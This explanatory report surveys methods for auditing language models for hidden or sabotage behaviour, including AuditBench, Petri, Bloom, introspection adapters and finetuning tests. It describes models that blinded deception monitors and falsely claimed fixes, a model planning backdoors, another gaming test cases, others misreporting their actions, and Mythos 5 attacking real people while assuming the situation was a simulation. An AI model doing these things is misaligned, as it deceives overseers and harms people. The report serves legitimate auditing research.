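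The sabotage was sometimes blatant. One model had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. It left the memory problem alone, changed the functions that look for signs of deception so that they found nothing, and said it had fixed the service. In another transcript, a model correctly refused to release an AI system without authorisation, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, which someone who saw only its actions would have missed.

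### Where the agent lost the evidence

Without Bowman, the agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, although it had good evidence against all of them. It almost always identified the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts. But for the two models trained on subtle damage, it left the sabotage out of its overall report, and their average scores were similar to those of the benign models.

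Average scores are a poor way to find rare events because a few high-scoring transcripts barely change them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a model's transcripts contain open sabotage and score 9 out of 10, while the others average 2. The sabotage raises the model's average by only 0.07, which is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between models. Bowman instead sorted the transcripts by score and read the highest-scoring ones first. Sorting by the score for unprompted bizarre behaviour led him to many of the incriminating examples.

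The super-agent in the hidden-objective game had lost correct answers in a similar way. In both cases the agent did well on a single investigation or transcript but failed when it had to decide which of many findings mattered. For the saboteurs, an expert could make up for this in two hours because the agent had already ranked most of the relevant transcripts near the top.

All five models behaved worse than the Claude models customers use, which further complicated the audit. For instance, the benign Sonnet 4.5 Internal once gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman had to judge whether this was sabotage or general unreliability. He looked for further clear examples and found none.

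Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have found all three saboteurs by itself if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Sonnet 4.5. But a company that used the released model as its baseline here would also have flagged both benign models, because they scored clearly worse than the released model. Interpreting an agent's scores requires a suitable comparison, and there may not be one for a new model with unusual training.

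Bowman missed some evidence. When the researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed," and let it continue as plain text, outside its role as an assistant, it wrote that it planned to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors". Nobody tried this during the two hours, but that didn't affect the verdict because there was plenty of other evidence against the model.

### How far the result extends

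Five models are a small sample. The auditor caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms on the two benign models, but the one-sided 95% limits are wide: the true recall for models of this kind could be as low as 37%, and the false-positive rate as high as 78%. The test also had only one auditor, who was one of the researchers and had more practice at this work than almost anyone. A company without such a person would rely on the agent's report, which missed two of the three saboteurs.

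The models were also easier to catch than the researchers intended. The researchers meant to confine the sabotage to work for Anthropic, but it spread to some unrelated coding tasks, which gave the agent more chances to find it. Some of the most incriminating statements came from the models' private reasoning or from words the agent had written for them, and those methods may work only on models trained in this artificial way. Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of all three models, which makes this limitation less important.

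The larger limitation is that these saboteurs were not trained to hide. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's audit would notice a current Claude model that openly sabotaged the company, but little evidence that it would notice one whose bad work looks like honest error. In that case no single transcript is incriminating, so an auditor has to compare performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do effectively. People also struggled with this in the sandbagging game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in full in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

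The result also doesn't settle what happens when a model recognises an audit and behaves better because of it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared audit transcripts with real use and found that recognition is a realistic concern. Its measure of realism averaged only 4.6%, and rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. An outside auditor would have to ask the provider for this material.

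Anthropic now routinely runs an audit of this kind when it assesses a new model. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that by April 2026 the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions per model, with a separate judge model scoring the target on about 30 aspects of its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on the audit. The company can see from such a score that something got worse, but to find out what and why, it still has to read the transcripts and sometimes check the training configuration.

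The scenarios for those 2,300 sessions came from about 1,150 descriptions written by hand, compared with 255 seeds in the test published in July 2025. If each description takes ten minutes, writing them all would take 192 hours and cost about $28,750. Reusing them for ten models would reduce the cost to $2,875 per model, though people would still have to add scenarios as models take on new kinds of work.

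## AuditBench and the value of different tools

Anthropic tested its investigator agent on a single flawed model, which could not show how the agent would do on other models or which of its tools were useful. In February 2026, several of the same researchers released AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models that anyone can download. Their March post, *AuditBench*, reports how one agent performed on all 56 models with 13 sets of tools.

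The set covers 14 planted behaviours, with four models for each. Some behaviours are hard to miss, such as flattering every user or getting more upbeat as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model praises whatever an Anthropic researcher shows it but gives everyone else ordinary feedback. Another hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when the task appears to be producing synthetic data.

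### How the team built the models

Every model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. For the first, it told a Claude model to act out the behaviour, recorded about 6,000 conversations and trained Llama on them. For the second, it trained Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour, and Llama adopted it. The red team in the hidden-objective game had used much the same method.

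At this stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. So the team had another AI model interrogate them and used the transcripts to train them not to confess. In the milder version, the models learned from transcripts in which an AI model had rewritten every confession. The stronger version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO cut the confession rate to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones.

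### The agent and its tools

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even for early 2026. It was told that the target had a planted behaviour, and was instructed to keep several hypotheses open and to compare each suspected trigger with close variants that differed in one respect. The agent submitted up to ten candidates, and a judge model counted the audit as solved if any matched the planted behaviour. The team ran each set of tools 16 times on each model, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

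In the default set, the agent could only chat with the target and write its system prompt, roughly what a customer can do through most commercial APIs. The other 12 sets each added a tool. Three of the black-box tools had also appeared in the hidden-objective game: prefilling the model's answer, having it write the user's messages, and having it continue plain text outside the chat format.

Each of these three also had a version with a helper model, which the team calls scaffolding. The agent gives the helper a hint about what to explore, the helper writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent reads the target's responses to all of them. A seventh black-box tool gave the agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations that Petri, the red-teaming agent, had held with the target.

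The white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. Another was an activation oracle, a second language model that has learned to answer questions about the target's activations. The last two used steering, which changes the activations x while the target is writing:

x′ = x + αv.

To make the target more honest, the team recorded its activations for an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracted the dishonest activations from the honest ones to get a vector, v. The team then steered the target with v, scaled by α. They set α to 0.75 as a compromise, because higher values drew out more evidence but made the text less coherent.

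### Which tools helped

*AuditBench* gives the rate for the default agent. The other rates below are from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which added its own tool in April.

| What the agent had | Access | Average solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | Black-box | about 37% |
| Best of the original white-box tools | White-box | 44% |
| Best tool with a helper model | Black-box | 53% |
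| Introspection adapter (April 2026) | White-box | 59% |

The model that praises Anthropic researchers shows how a helper could lead the agent to a hidden behavior. The model behaves normally in ordinary conversation, so the default agent rarely suspected anything, and none of the original white-box tools helped. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent then tried introducing itself as a researcher from various companies and saw that the model treated them differently. With this tool and its helper, the agent solved 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

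White-box tools did provide useful information. In tests on one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the default agent detected this opposition in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which returned features about regulation and AI governance, and in 14 with the activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with a helper that wrote prefilled openings or plain text and did not examine the model's internals.

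Each average comes from 896 runs, so chance differences between runs give it a standard error of at most √(0.25 / 896), or 1.7 percentage points. For the gap between two tools, the standard error is at most about 2.4 points, and the best helper tool's lead of 9 points over the original white-box tools is much larger than that. But the set has only 14 behaviours, and repeated runs on them don't show how well a tool would do on others. In the extreme case, where the agent always finds some behaviours and never finds the others, a solve rate of 37% has a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63 / 14), or 13 points. The ranking of the tools is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because every tool was tested on the same models.

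The agent's success depended more on how the team had trained the model than on which tool the agent used. Across all the tools, the agent solved an average of 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, and 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations with KTO. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool in the group, the standard error of the difference between a tool and chat alone is about 4 points, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped with these models.

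Training on documents probably makes a model easier to audit because the documents describe the behaviour in words, which the model can repeat when made to write outside its usual role. A model trained on demonstrations has only seen examples of the behaviour. The team says it doesn't know which kind of model is closer to future frontier models. Real faults seldom come with such documents, so the lower figure seems the safer guide for a real audit.

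The scoring was also generous. A reader who had talked to the researchers reported in the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench* that the default rate was high partly because ten guesses set a low bar, and partly because the secrecy training hadn't worked at all on some behaviours. Flattery, deference, self-promotion and emotional manipulation are well-known faults of chatbots. A fixed list that named them would cover 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29%, without a single question to the model, if the judge accepted such general descriptions. (The agent's instructions said that vague ones would not count.)

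A client would also have to pay an expert to check the agent's guesses. If the agent submits ten candidates, at most one is the planted behaviour, and even with the best helper tool, none is correct 47% of the time. An expert who spends 15 minutes on each candidate needs 2.5 hours to check all ten, which costs $375 at $150 an hour. Counting the audits with no correct candidate, checking costs about $700 for each behaviour found. AuditBench contains no harmless models, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

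### Why good evidence can go to waste

The team also tried each tool without the agent and had a judge model decide whether the output would point an auditor towards the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but barely improved the agent's solve rate, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One target cheats at programming. Given an impossible problem and a few test cases, it writes code that returns the expected answers for those cases and presents it as a full solution. When the agent audited this model with the sparse autoencoder, the tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was a strong hint, but to use it the agent had to guess that the target did something odd with test cases, and then set an impossible problem that included some. The agent instead asked generic puzzles and coding questions, which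 did not trigger the cheating, so it missed the behaviour.

The agent made a similar mistake with the model that grows more enthusiastic. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. As in the hidden-objective game, the hard part was forming the hypothesis, since evidence for a behaviour is easy to recognise once you know what the behaviour is.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue plain text, it never did so. With this plain version of the tool, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on document-trained behaviours that the helper version reliably brought out. If it also used the tool in a third of runs on those models, and succeeded only in those runs, then it solved 0.15 / 0.33, or about 45%, of the runs that used the tool. So reminding the agent to use its tools would help, but wouldn't be enough. The agent also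 chose weak inputs, such as prefilled openings that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper improved results mainly by supplying many good inputs at once.

Some tools hindered the agent. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in default runs, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which wasn't among the planted behaviours. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, so they were a poor match for the planted behaviours. Steering towards honesty made some targets report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the easiest group of models, the summaries lowered the solve rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

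A company that buys or builds an auditing tool should therefore test it with the agent that will use it. The gap may narrow with better agents, as the team expects, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

### White-box tools after AuditBench

The secrecy training in *AuditBench* seemed to hinder white-box tools as much as black-box ones. One commenter had expected it to favour white-box tools, because it taught the models to withstand questioning but was not designed to disguise their activations. They placed this outcome in the bottom tenth of their expectations. Another commenter replied that the result was stronger evidence against current tools than against the whole idea of looking inside a model, since researchers had explored only a small part of what was possible.

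The introspection adapter supports the second commenter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers can train and attach to a model without changing the rest. Shenoy and colleagues made about 600 versions of Llama, each with a known planted behaviour, and then trained a single adapter A that had to make every version describe its own behaviour. Training minimised

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

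where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that planted behaviour i, x is a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is the correct description. Only A changes during this training. Since the same A has to work for all the versions, it can't simply memorise one answer. A further round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their planted behaviour correctly at least once. The agent using the adapter solved only 59% of audits, so the gap between the tool's performance and the agent's remained.

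Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the Llama replica of the hidden-objective model. The adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but the model never said that it was seeking high scores from reward models. An auditor would therefore have a long list of behaviours but no explanation for them. On two models from the sandbagging game, 33.0% of the answers reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that did not sandbag, a high false-alarm rate.

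A provider could use this tool on many versions of its own models, because one adapter works for all of them, but the provider would first have to plant hundreds of behaviours in the same base model. The adapter is also worse at describing faults that the base model already had. In a test with two behaviours, it described them correctly 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers planted them after training the adapter, but 8% and 10% of the time when the base model already had them.

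*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes another approach, which is to compare a model with the one it came from. Its white-box method subtracts the old weights from the new and splits the difference into a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Keeping only the first pattern isolates much of what the planting did. This gave large improvements on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on demonstration-trained ones, which were the hard cases before. A black-box method matched it. That method looks for words that the altered model favours more than a reference model does, even when they are too unlikely to appear in normal output. The reference can be a model with instructions to be safe, so the auditor doesn't need the original.

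### What model users can take from this

The good black-box results are encouraging for a hospital or a small firm, but the best black-box tools need more access than most customers have. The auditor must be able to make the target model write the user's messages or continue text outside the chat format. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do this, but a customer with an ordinary chat product usually can't, so 37% is a more relevant figure for that customer than 53%.

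Such a customer could still have a helper model write a hundred ordinary questions. AuditBench did not test that as a separate tool. Petri is the closest tool it tested, and it did not help on the easiest models, although scenarios that fitted the planted behaviours might have worked better.

According to *AuditBench*, the default agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, because these appear in nearly every response. It had trouble with behaviours that depend on who is asking or what they are asking about. A hospital would probably notice on its own that a chatbot flatters everybody, but it is less likely to notice that the chatbot gives worse advice to one group of patients. The default agent is of little help with that second problem unless somebody suggests the right group.

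Smaller and more specialised models may be easier to audit from outside. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access audited clinical prediction networks from start to finish. It chose a reference, searched for departures from it, measured them and described them in plain language. Because the audit needed only queries, a vendor would not have to disclose its weights. A few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model also reported the networks' noise and accidents of training as faithfully as the structure deliberately planted in them, so a hospital would still need someone who could tell which findings mattered to patients.

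### Do the models show their planted behaviours?

A solve rate means little if the target model doesn't behave as its makers say. AuditBench checked its models by running 50 scenarios on each and having a judge model score the planted behaviour from 1 to 10. All 56 models scored above the original Llama.

The team also had a judge model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours the team had not meant to plant. It found one that was reproducible, in which some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these targets had KTO training. The team traced the problem to the KTO training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. The team then reran its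 experiments. The rates by training method given above are from these later runs, while the averages by tool seem to be from before the correction.

This was a small explanatory audit of a fault nobody had planted, and the automated part went well. But the judge model also flagged other odd behaviours that the team could not reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts. Finding the cause of the fault also required access to the training data.

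In November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They wanted some AuditBench models for an experiment and set two criteria in advance. The model had to show the behaviour more than 50% of the time on prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the unmodified model's also had to be above 20 percentage points. Of the 13 models they screened, 7 passed.

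| Planted behaviour | Result of the screen |
| --- | --- |
| Opposes specific AI regulations | Passed |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | Passed |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | Passed |
| Invents citations on AI safety | Passed |
| Encourages emotional attachment | Passed |
| Defends the dignity of objects | Passed |
| Hard-codes answers to test cases | Passed |
| Hides AI-welfare messages in synthetic data | Failed |
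| Defers to users who are wrong | Failed |
| Flatters the user | Failed |
| Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit | Failed |
| Favours Russia's geopolitical interests | Failed |
| Promotes itself | Failed |
| Gets peppier during a conversation | Not screened |

Kane and colleagues used versions built on Qwen3-14B and trained with demonstrations and KTO, not the models behind the solve rates. Qwen3-14B is about a fifth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, and a larger model may learn a behaviour more thoroughly from the same data. A model can also fail the second criterion because the unmodified model already shows the behaviour, which is quite possible for flattery. A behaviour that appears in 30% of relevant conversations would fail the screen, though a customer might care about it a great deal. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 29% to 77%.

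Still, the screen exposes an ambiguity in every solve rate. Let v be the share of models that clearly show their behaviour, s₁ the agent's solve rate on those, and s₀ its solve rate on the rest. The overall solve rate is

S = v s₁ + (1 − v) s₀.

On the Llama models with demonstrations and KTO training, S was 22.2%. If 7 in 13 of these models clearly showed their behaviour, as with Qwen, and the agent never solved the others, then s₁ would be 0.222 / 0.54, or about 41%. That is nearly twice S, and many of the agent's failures would be on models that barely showed the behaviour it was looking for. If the agent solved 10% of the others by naming common faults, s₁ would be about 33%.

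The screen also raises doubts about some of the successes. Flattery and self-promotion were among the behaviours the default agent found most reliably in the Llama models, but both failed the screen in the Qwen versions. Llama may have learned them better, or the agent may have got credit for finding a fault that most chatbots have to some degree. Publishing each model's trigger rate next to its solve rate, and including the unmodified model among the benchmark's targets, would settle this.

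### Testing for a behaviour by training it a little

Kane and colleagues had screened the models to try out a new kind of test. It starts from the idea that a model should need less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets only a randomly chosen fraction p of an adapter's weights change. If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, the score is

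R = e(p) / e(1),

the share of the full effect that the restricted training achieves. A model that already has the behaviour should reach a high R at a small p. The auditor compares it with a model believed not to have the behaviour, or with other behaviours in the same model.

The researchers first built five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prefilling and role-changing attacks, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish these models from harmless ones. After training on 5% of the weights, all five showed their behaviour more strongly than the harmless versions did. When the researchers instead compared behaviours within each model, without the harmless versions, the test identified the right behaviour in four of the five.

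The test also separated all seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the weights. The training examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For the model that protects animals, they were unrequested vegan versions of people's menus. With seven successes in seven attempts, the true success rate on such models could still be as low as 65% (one-sided 95% limit). The AuditBench models had already been trained in some odd behaviour, though, and the unmodified Qwen hadn't, so they might pick up any odd behaviour faster. Running the seven sets of examples on all seven models would show whether they do.

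The result on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had no planted behaviour, is more persuasive. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it had not run. The search had found no prompts that made it lash out at the user in roughly a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

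The test can confirm a suspicion only after someone has formed it and prepared examples of the suspected behavior. It also doesn't identify the trigger, so an auditor could learn that a model sometimes omits safety warnings without learning when. Kane and colleagues say they have not established its false-positive or false-negative rate. The right fraction of weights to train also varies. It was 3% to 10% for most of the small models and 15% to 25% for emotional outbursts in Google's Gemma, and the difference tends to disappear when all the weights can change. An auditor therefore has to try several fractions. Model users would need the weights, or a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models and adapts that service for the test.

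The computing is cheap. The AuditBench part of the study took about 72 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. That is roughly 10 hours per behaviour, which covers seven fractions with five repeats each on both the suspect model and the control. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, testing one suspected behaviour costs about $40, the same as 16 minutes of an expert's time.

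## Open tools for behavioural audits by outsiders

Petri and Bloom are open-source auditing tools released by Anthropic. Both work by exchanging messages with the target model, so users don't need its weights. Petri puts a model through many situations and looks for any worrying behaviour, while Bloom measures how often a model shows one behaviour the user specifies. A hospital or a software firm could run either tool on a model it buys.

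Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) in October 2025. With version 3.0, in May 2026, it handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. The new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately, and it incorporates Bloom.

### One Petri audit, step by step

Petri works much like the red-teaming agent from the Claude Opus 4 audit, and starts from a seed instruction. To test whether a model takes drastic action on its own when it discovers wrongdoing, a user might use the seed to request a scenario in which the model is checking a company's accounts, finds signs of fraud and can send email.

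The auditor, itself a language model, turns the seed into a simulation. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the manager who assigns the work, and makes up the email program's responses and the contents of any file the target opens, such as a ledger. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 30 turns of this simulation per audit in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

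A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and taking unprompted initiative. If the target emailed a regulator about the fraud, the transcript should score high on initiative and be near the top of the list for the tool's user to read. That person has to decide whether the target acted unprompted, whether the scenario was plausible and whether sending the email was wrong.

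Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target with each of two auditors, and three judge models scored all 362 transcripts. xAI's Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. When the researchers read its transcripts, they found that Grok 4 repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. This pattern comes closer than the score to explaining the behaviour, but finding it required human readers.

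Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the package for Petri 3.0, automates the scenario, the conversation, the simulated tools and the scoring. This removes nearly all of d, the hours spent designing data, from the cost formula. Anthropic says a user can test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort". People still write the seeds, and the Petri team spends most of that time thinking up situations. It then tries drafts on a few models, reads the transcripts and rewrites whatever the auditor misunderstood.

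Most of the computing cost comes from both models rereading the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the two models read 2 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens over 30 turns. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, an audit with three judges costs about $3.50, and 362 audits cost about $1,270. Reading the 60 highest-scoring transcripts would add $750 in wages, as with the red-teaming agent.

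### Bloom and the frequency of one behaviour

In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies only a description of the behaviour to measure, with example transcripts if there are any. One agent works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear. A second agent invents scenarios, a third plays them out with the target model, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

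The team used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when asked to judge fairly. It generated three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Planning, refining and generating all this took "a few days". If that means three working days for one person, the labour cost $3,600, or about $56 per pairing.

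To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The team had also tuned the judge's instructions on mistakes by these same models. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, where it matters most for a threshold of 7.

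They also tested whether Bloom could distinguish planted behaviours from normal ones, using ten that Anthropic had earlier written into system prompts to test its evaluation agent. Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. It did not for self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

The rates depend a lot on which model runs the conversations. With Opus 4.1, the model that becomes peppier scored about 6 points above its ordinary version, while with GPT-5 the gap was 1 point. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of four Claude models, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased towards itself. A firm that uses Bloom to choose between two models should therefore repeat the comparison with a different evaluator before trusting a small difference.

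### Uses outside Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models might sabotage AI research. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, audits by AISI's Robert Kirk and others found that in 17% to 21% of cases, some models said they suspected they were being tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions an early collaboration with OpenAI.

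Researchers also use Petri to check the effects of training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes copies of GPT-4.1 that differed only in how the researchers had filtered their training data. The researchers ran 1,500 audits on each version, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. The untrained model averaged 2.82 for worrying behaviour, compared with 2.91 for the copy trained on data filtered by the researchers' own method and 3.04 for the copy trained on a random half of the data. The researchers claimed only that their method did better than the random half, and warned that the 1,500 scores are not independent, because audits for the same kind of failure tend to get similar scores.

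This matters for anyone who buys confidence by running more audits. With m audits in each group and a correlation ρ between scores in the same group, N audits carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were only 0.05 (an invented figure), 1,500 audits in groups of 100 would be worth about 250. Adding new kinds of scenario would help more than rerunning the old ones.

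### What a hospital could learn

Suppose a hospital's chatbot advises patients on whether to come in, and nurses notice that it sometimes tells people with chest pain to wait. Given a description of the problem, Bloom could produce 100 conversations and report, for example, that the chatbot gave this advice in 12 of them. Because these patients are invented, the rate among real patients could be quite different. The test also wouldn't show why the chatbot fails, which the hospital needs to know to protect the right patients.

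One nurse suspects that the chatbot underrates symptoms when a message contains spelling mistakes. To test this, the hospital could take 100 real messages, remove anything that identifies the patients, and make a second version of each with only the spelling corrected. It could then use Bloom's single-question mode, which lets the user specify the exact wording. Bloom's ordinary scenarios wouldn't work, because the tool doesn't guarantee that two conversations differ in exactly one respect.

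If the chatbot gives bad advice only on the misspelled version in b pairs, and only on the corrected version in c pairs, the effect of spelling and its standard error are

(b − c) / n and √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With n = 100, b = 18 and c = 4, misspelling raises the rate of bad advice by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital should still run each message several times, because Gupta and colleagues found that results for moderately difficult scenarios can change between runs.

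A clinician would have to decide what the right advice was, because Bloom's judge is not suited to checking whether an answer is objectively correct. Both versions of a message describe the same symptoms, so one judgement covers both, and 100 judgements are enough. At a minute each and $150 an hour, they would cost $250, probably more than the computing.

The hospital could then correct the spelling before messages reach the chatbot, or choose another product. To find out how the model came to depend on spelling, it would need the provider's help, as outsiders would have needed Anthropic's to learn that a typing error had left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training.

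This kind of comparison can also explain behaviour in longer conversations, though less cleanly. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made the same scenarios more realistic, the model raised the problem inside the company instead. They traced the drastic steps to a combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The realistic versions never contained that combination, but they also differed from the originals in several ways at once. A firm could use an ordinary API to run the further audits needed to show whether one of the three factors is enough to cause the drastic steps.

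### Barez's proposal for questions from non-specialists

The hospital's test depends on a nurse who suspects the spelling and someone who knows how to isolate it. In January 2026, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, by Barez at the University of Oxford, proposed a system that would let experts in other fields question a model and correct it without knowing how it works. Barez calls the proposal a research agenda and "not a finished system". Its eight research questions run from asking a question in ordinary language to making a checked and permanent change in the model.

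His main example is a family doctor who doubts a diagnosis and asks the system for the reason. The system looks inside the model and answers that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor replies that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different. An agent then finds the parts of the model responsible, compares several ways of editing them, makes the least damaging edit and reports what else changed.

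| Step | What exists | What Barez proposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the question into a hypothesis | Agents that form and test hypotheses, such as MAIA | Hypotheses about internal parts, drawn from a doctor's own words |
| Find the parts responsible | Sparse autoencoders; Query Circuits, which trace one input through a model | An agent that picks the method and level of detail |
| Explain them | Activation oracles and similar decoders, which put activations into words | Explanations in medical terms, judged by whether doctors catch more errors |
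| Correct the model | Steering, and methods such as ROME that edit single facts | Permanent edits with side effects predicted in advance |
| Check the result | Ordinary benchmarks | Tests of whether each correction carries over to similar patients |

Barez proposes a good standard for explanations, which is to measure whether they help a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis rather than how well they predict activations. An explanation that makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing would fail.

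The permanent edits are harder to accept. In another of the paper's examples, a patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight, and therefore to jet lag, and offers to correct this. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless, and many doctors would first want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, for which long flights are a known risk. An edit towards jet lag would make the model more dangerous for every later patient with these symptoms, so someone other than the doctor who requested it would have to review it.

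The system would also need white-box access and permission to change the model, which rules out most finished products.

### Models that suspect a test

Petri and Bloom can show only how a model behaves in a simulation, and recent models often notice that they are in one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the post). The institute's May report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned that audits could become harder. Some of the decline in monitorability since then has been faster than the institute expected,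 according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

Suppose, as the worst case, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of audits, an auditor will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 10% = 0.4% of them, or one or two in 362 transcripts. The auditor could exclude the transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, but that would leave only about 14, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

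A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tries to measure how often behaviour does change by examining the model's internals, and it counts a transcript if the evidence connects awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of audit transcripts met this criterion for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing on whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game evaluations, but 43% is too high to leave that untested.

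A model's suspicion that a situation isn't real weakens good behaviour as evidence much more than it excuses bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise auditors to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

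### Attempts at realism

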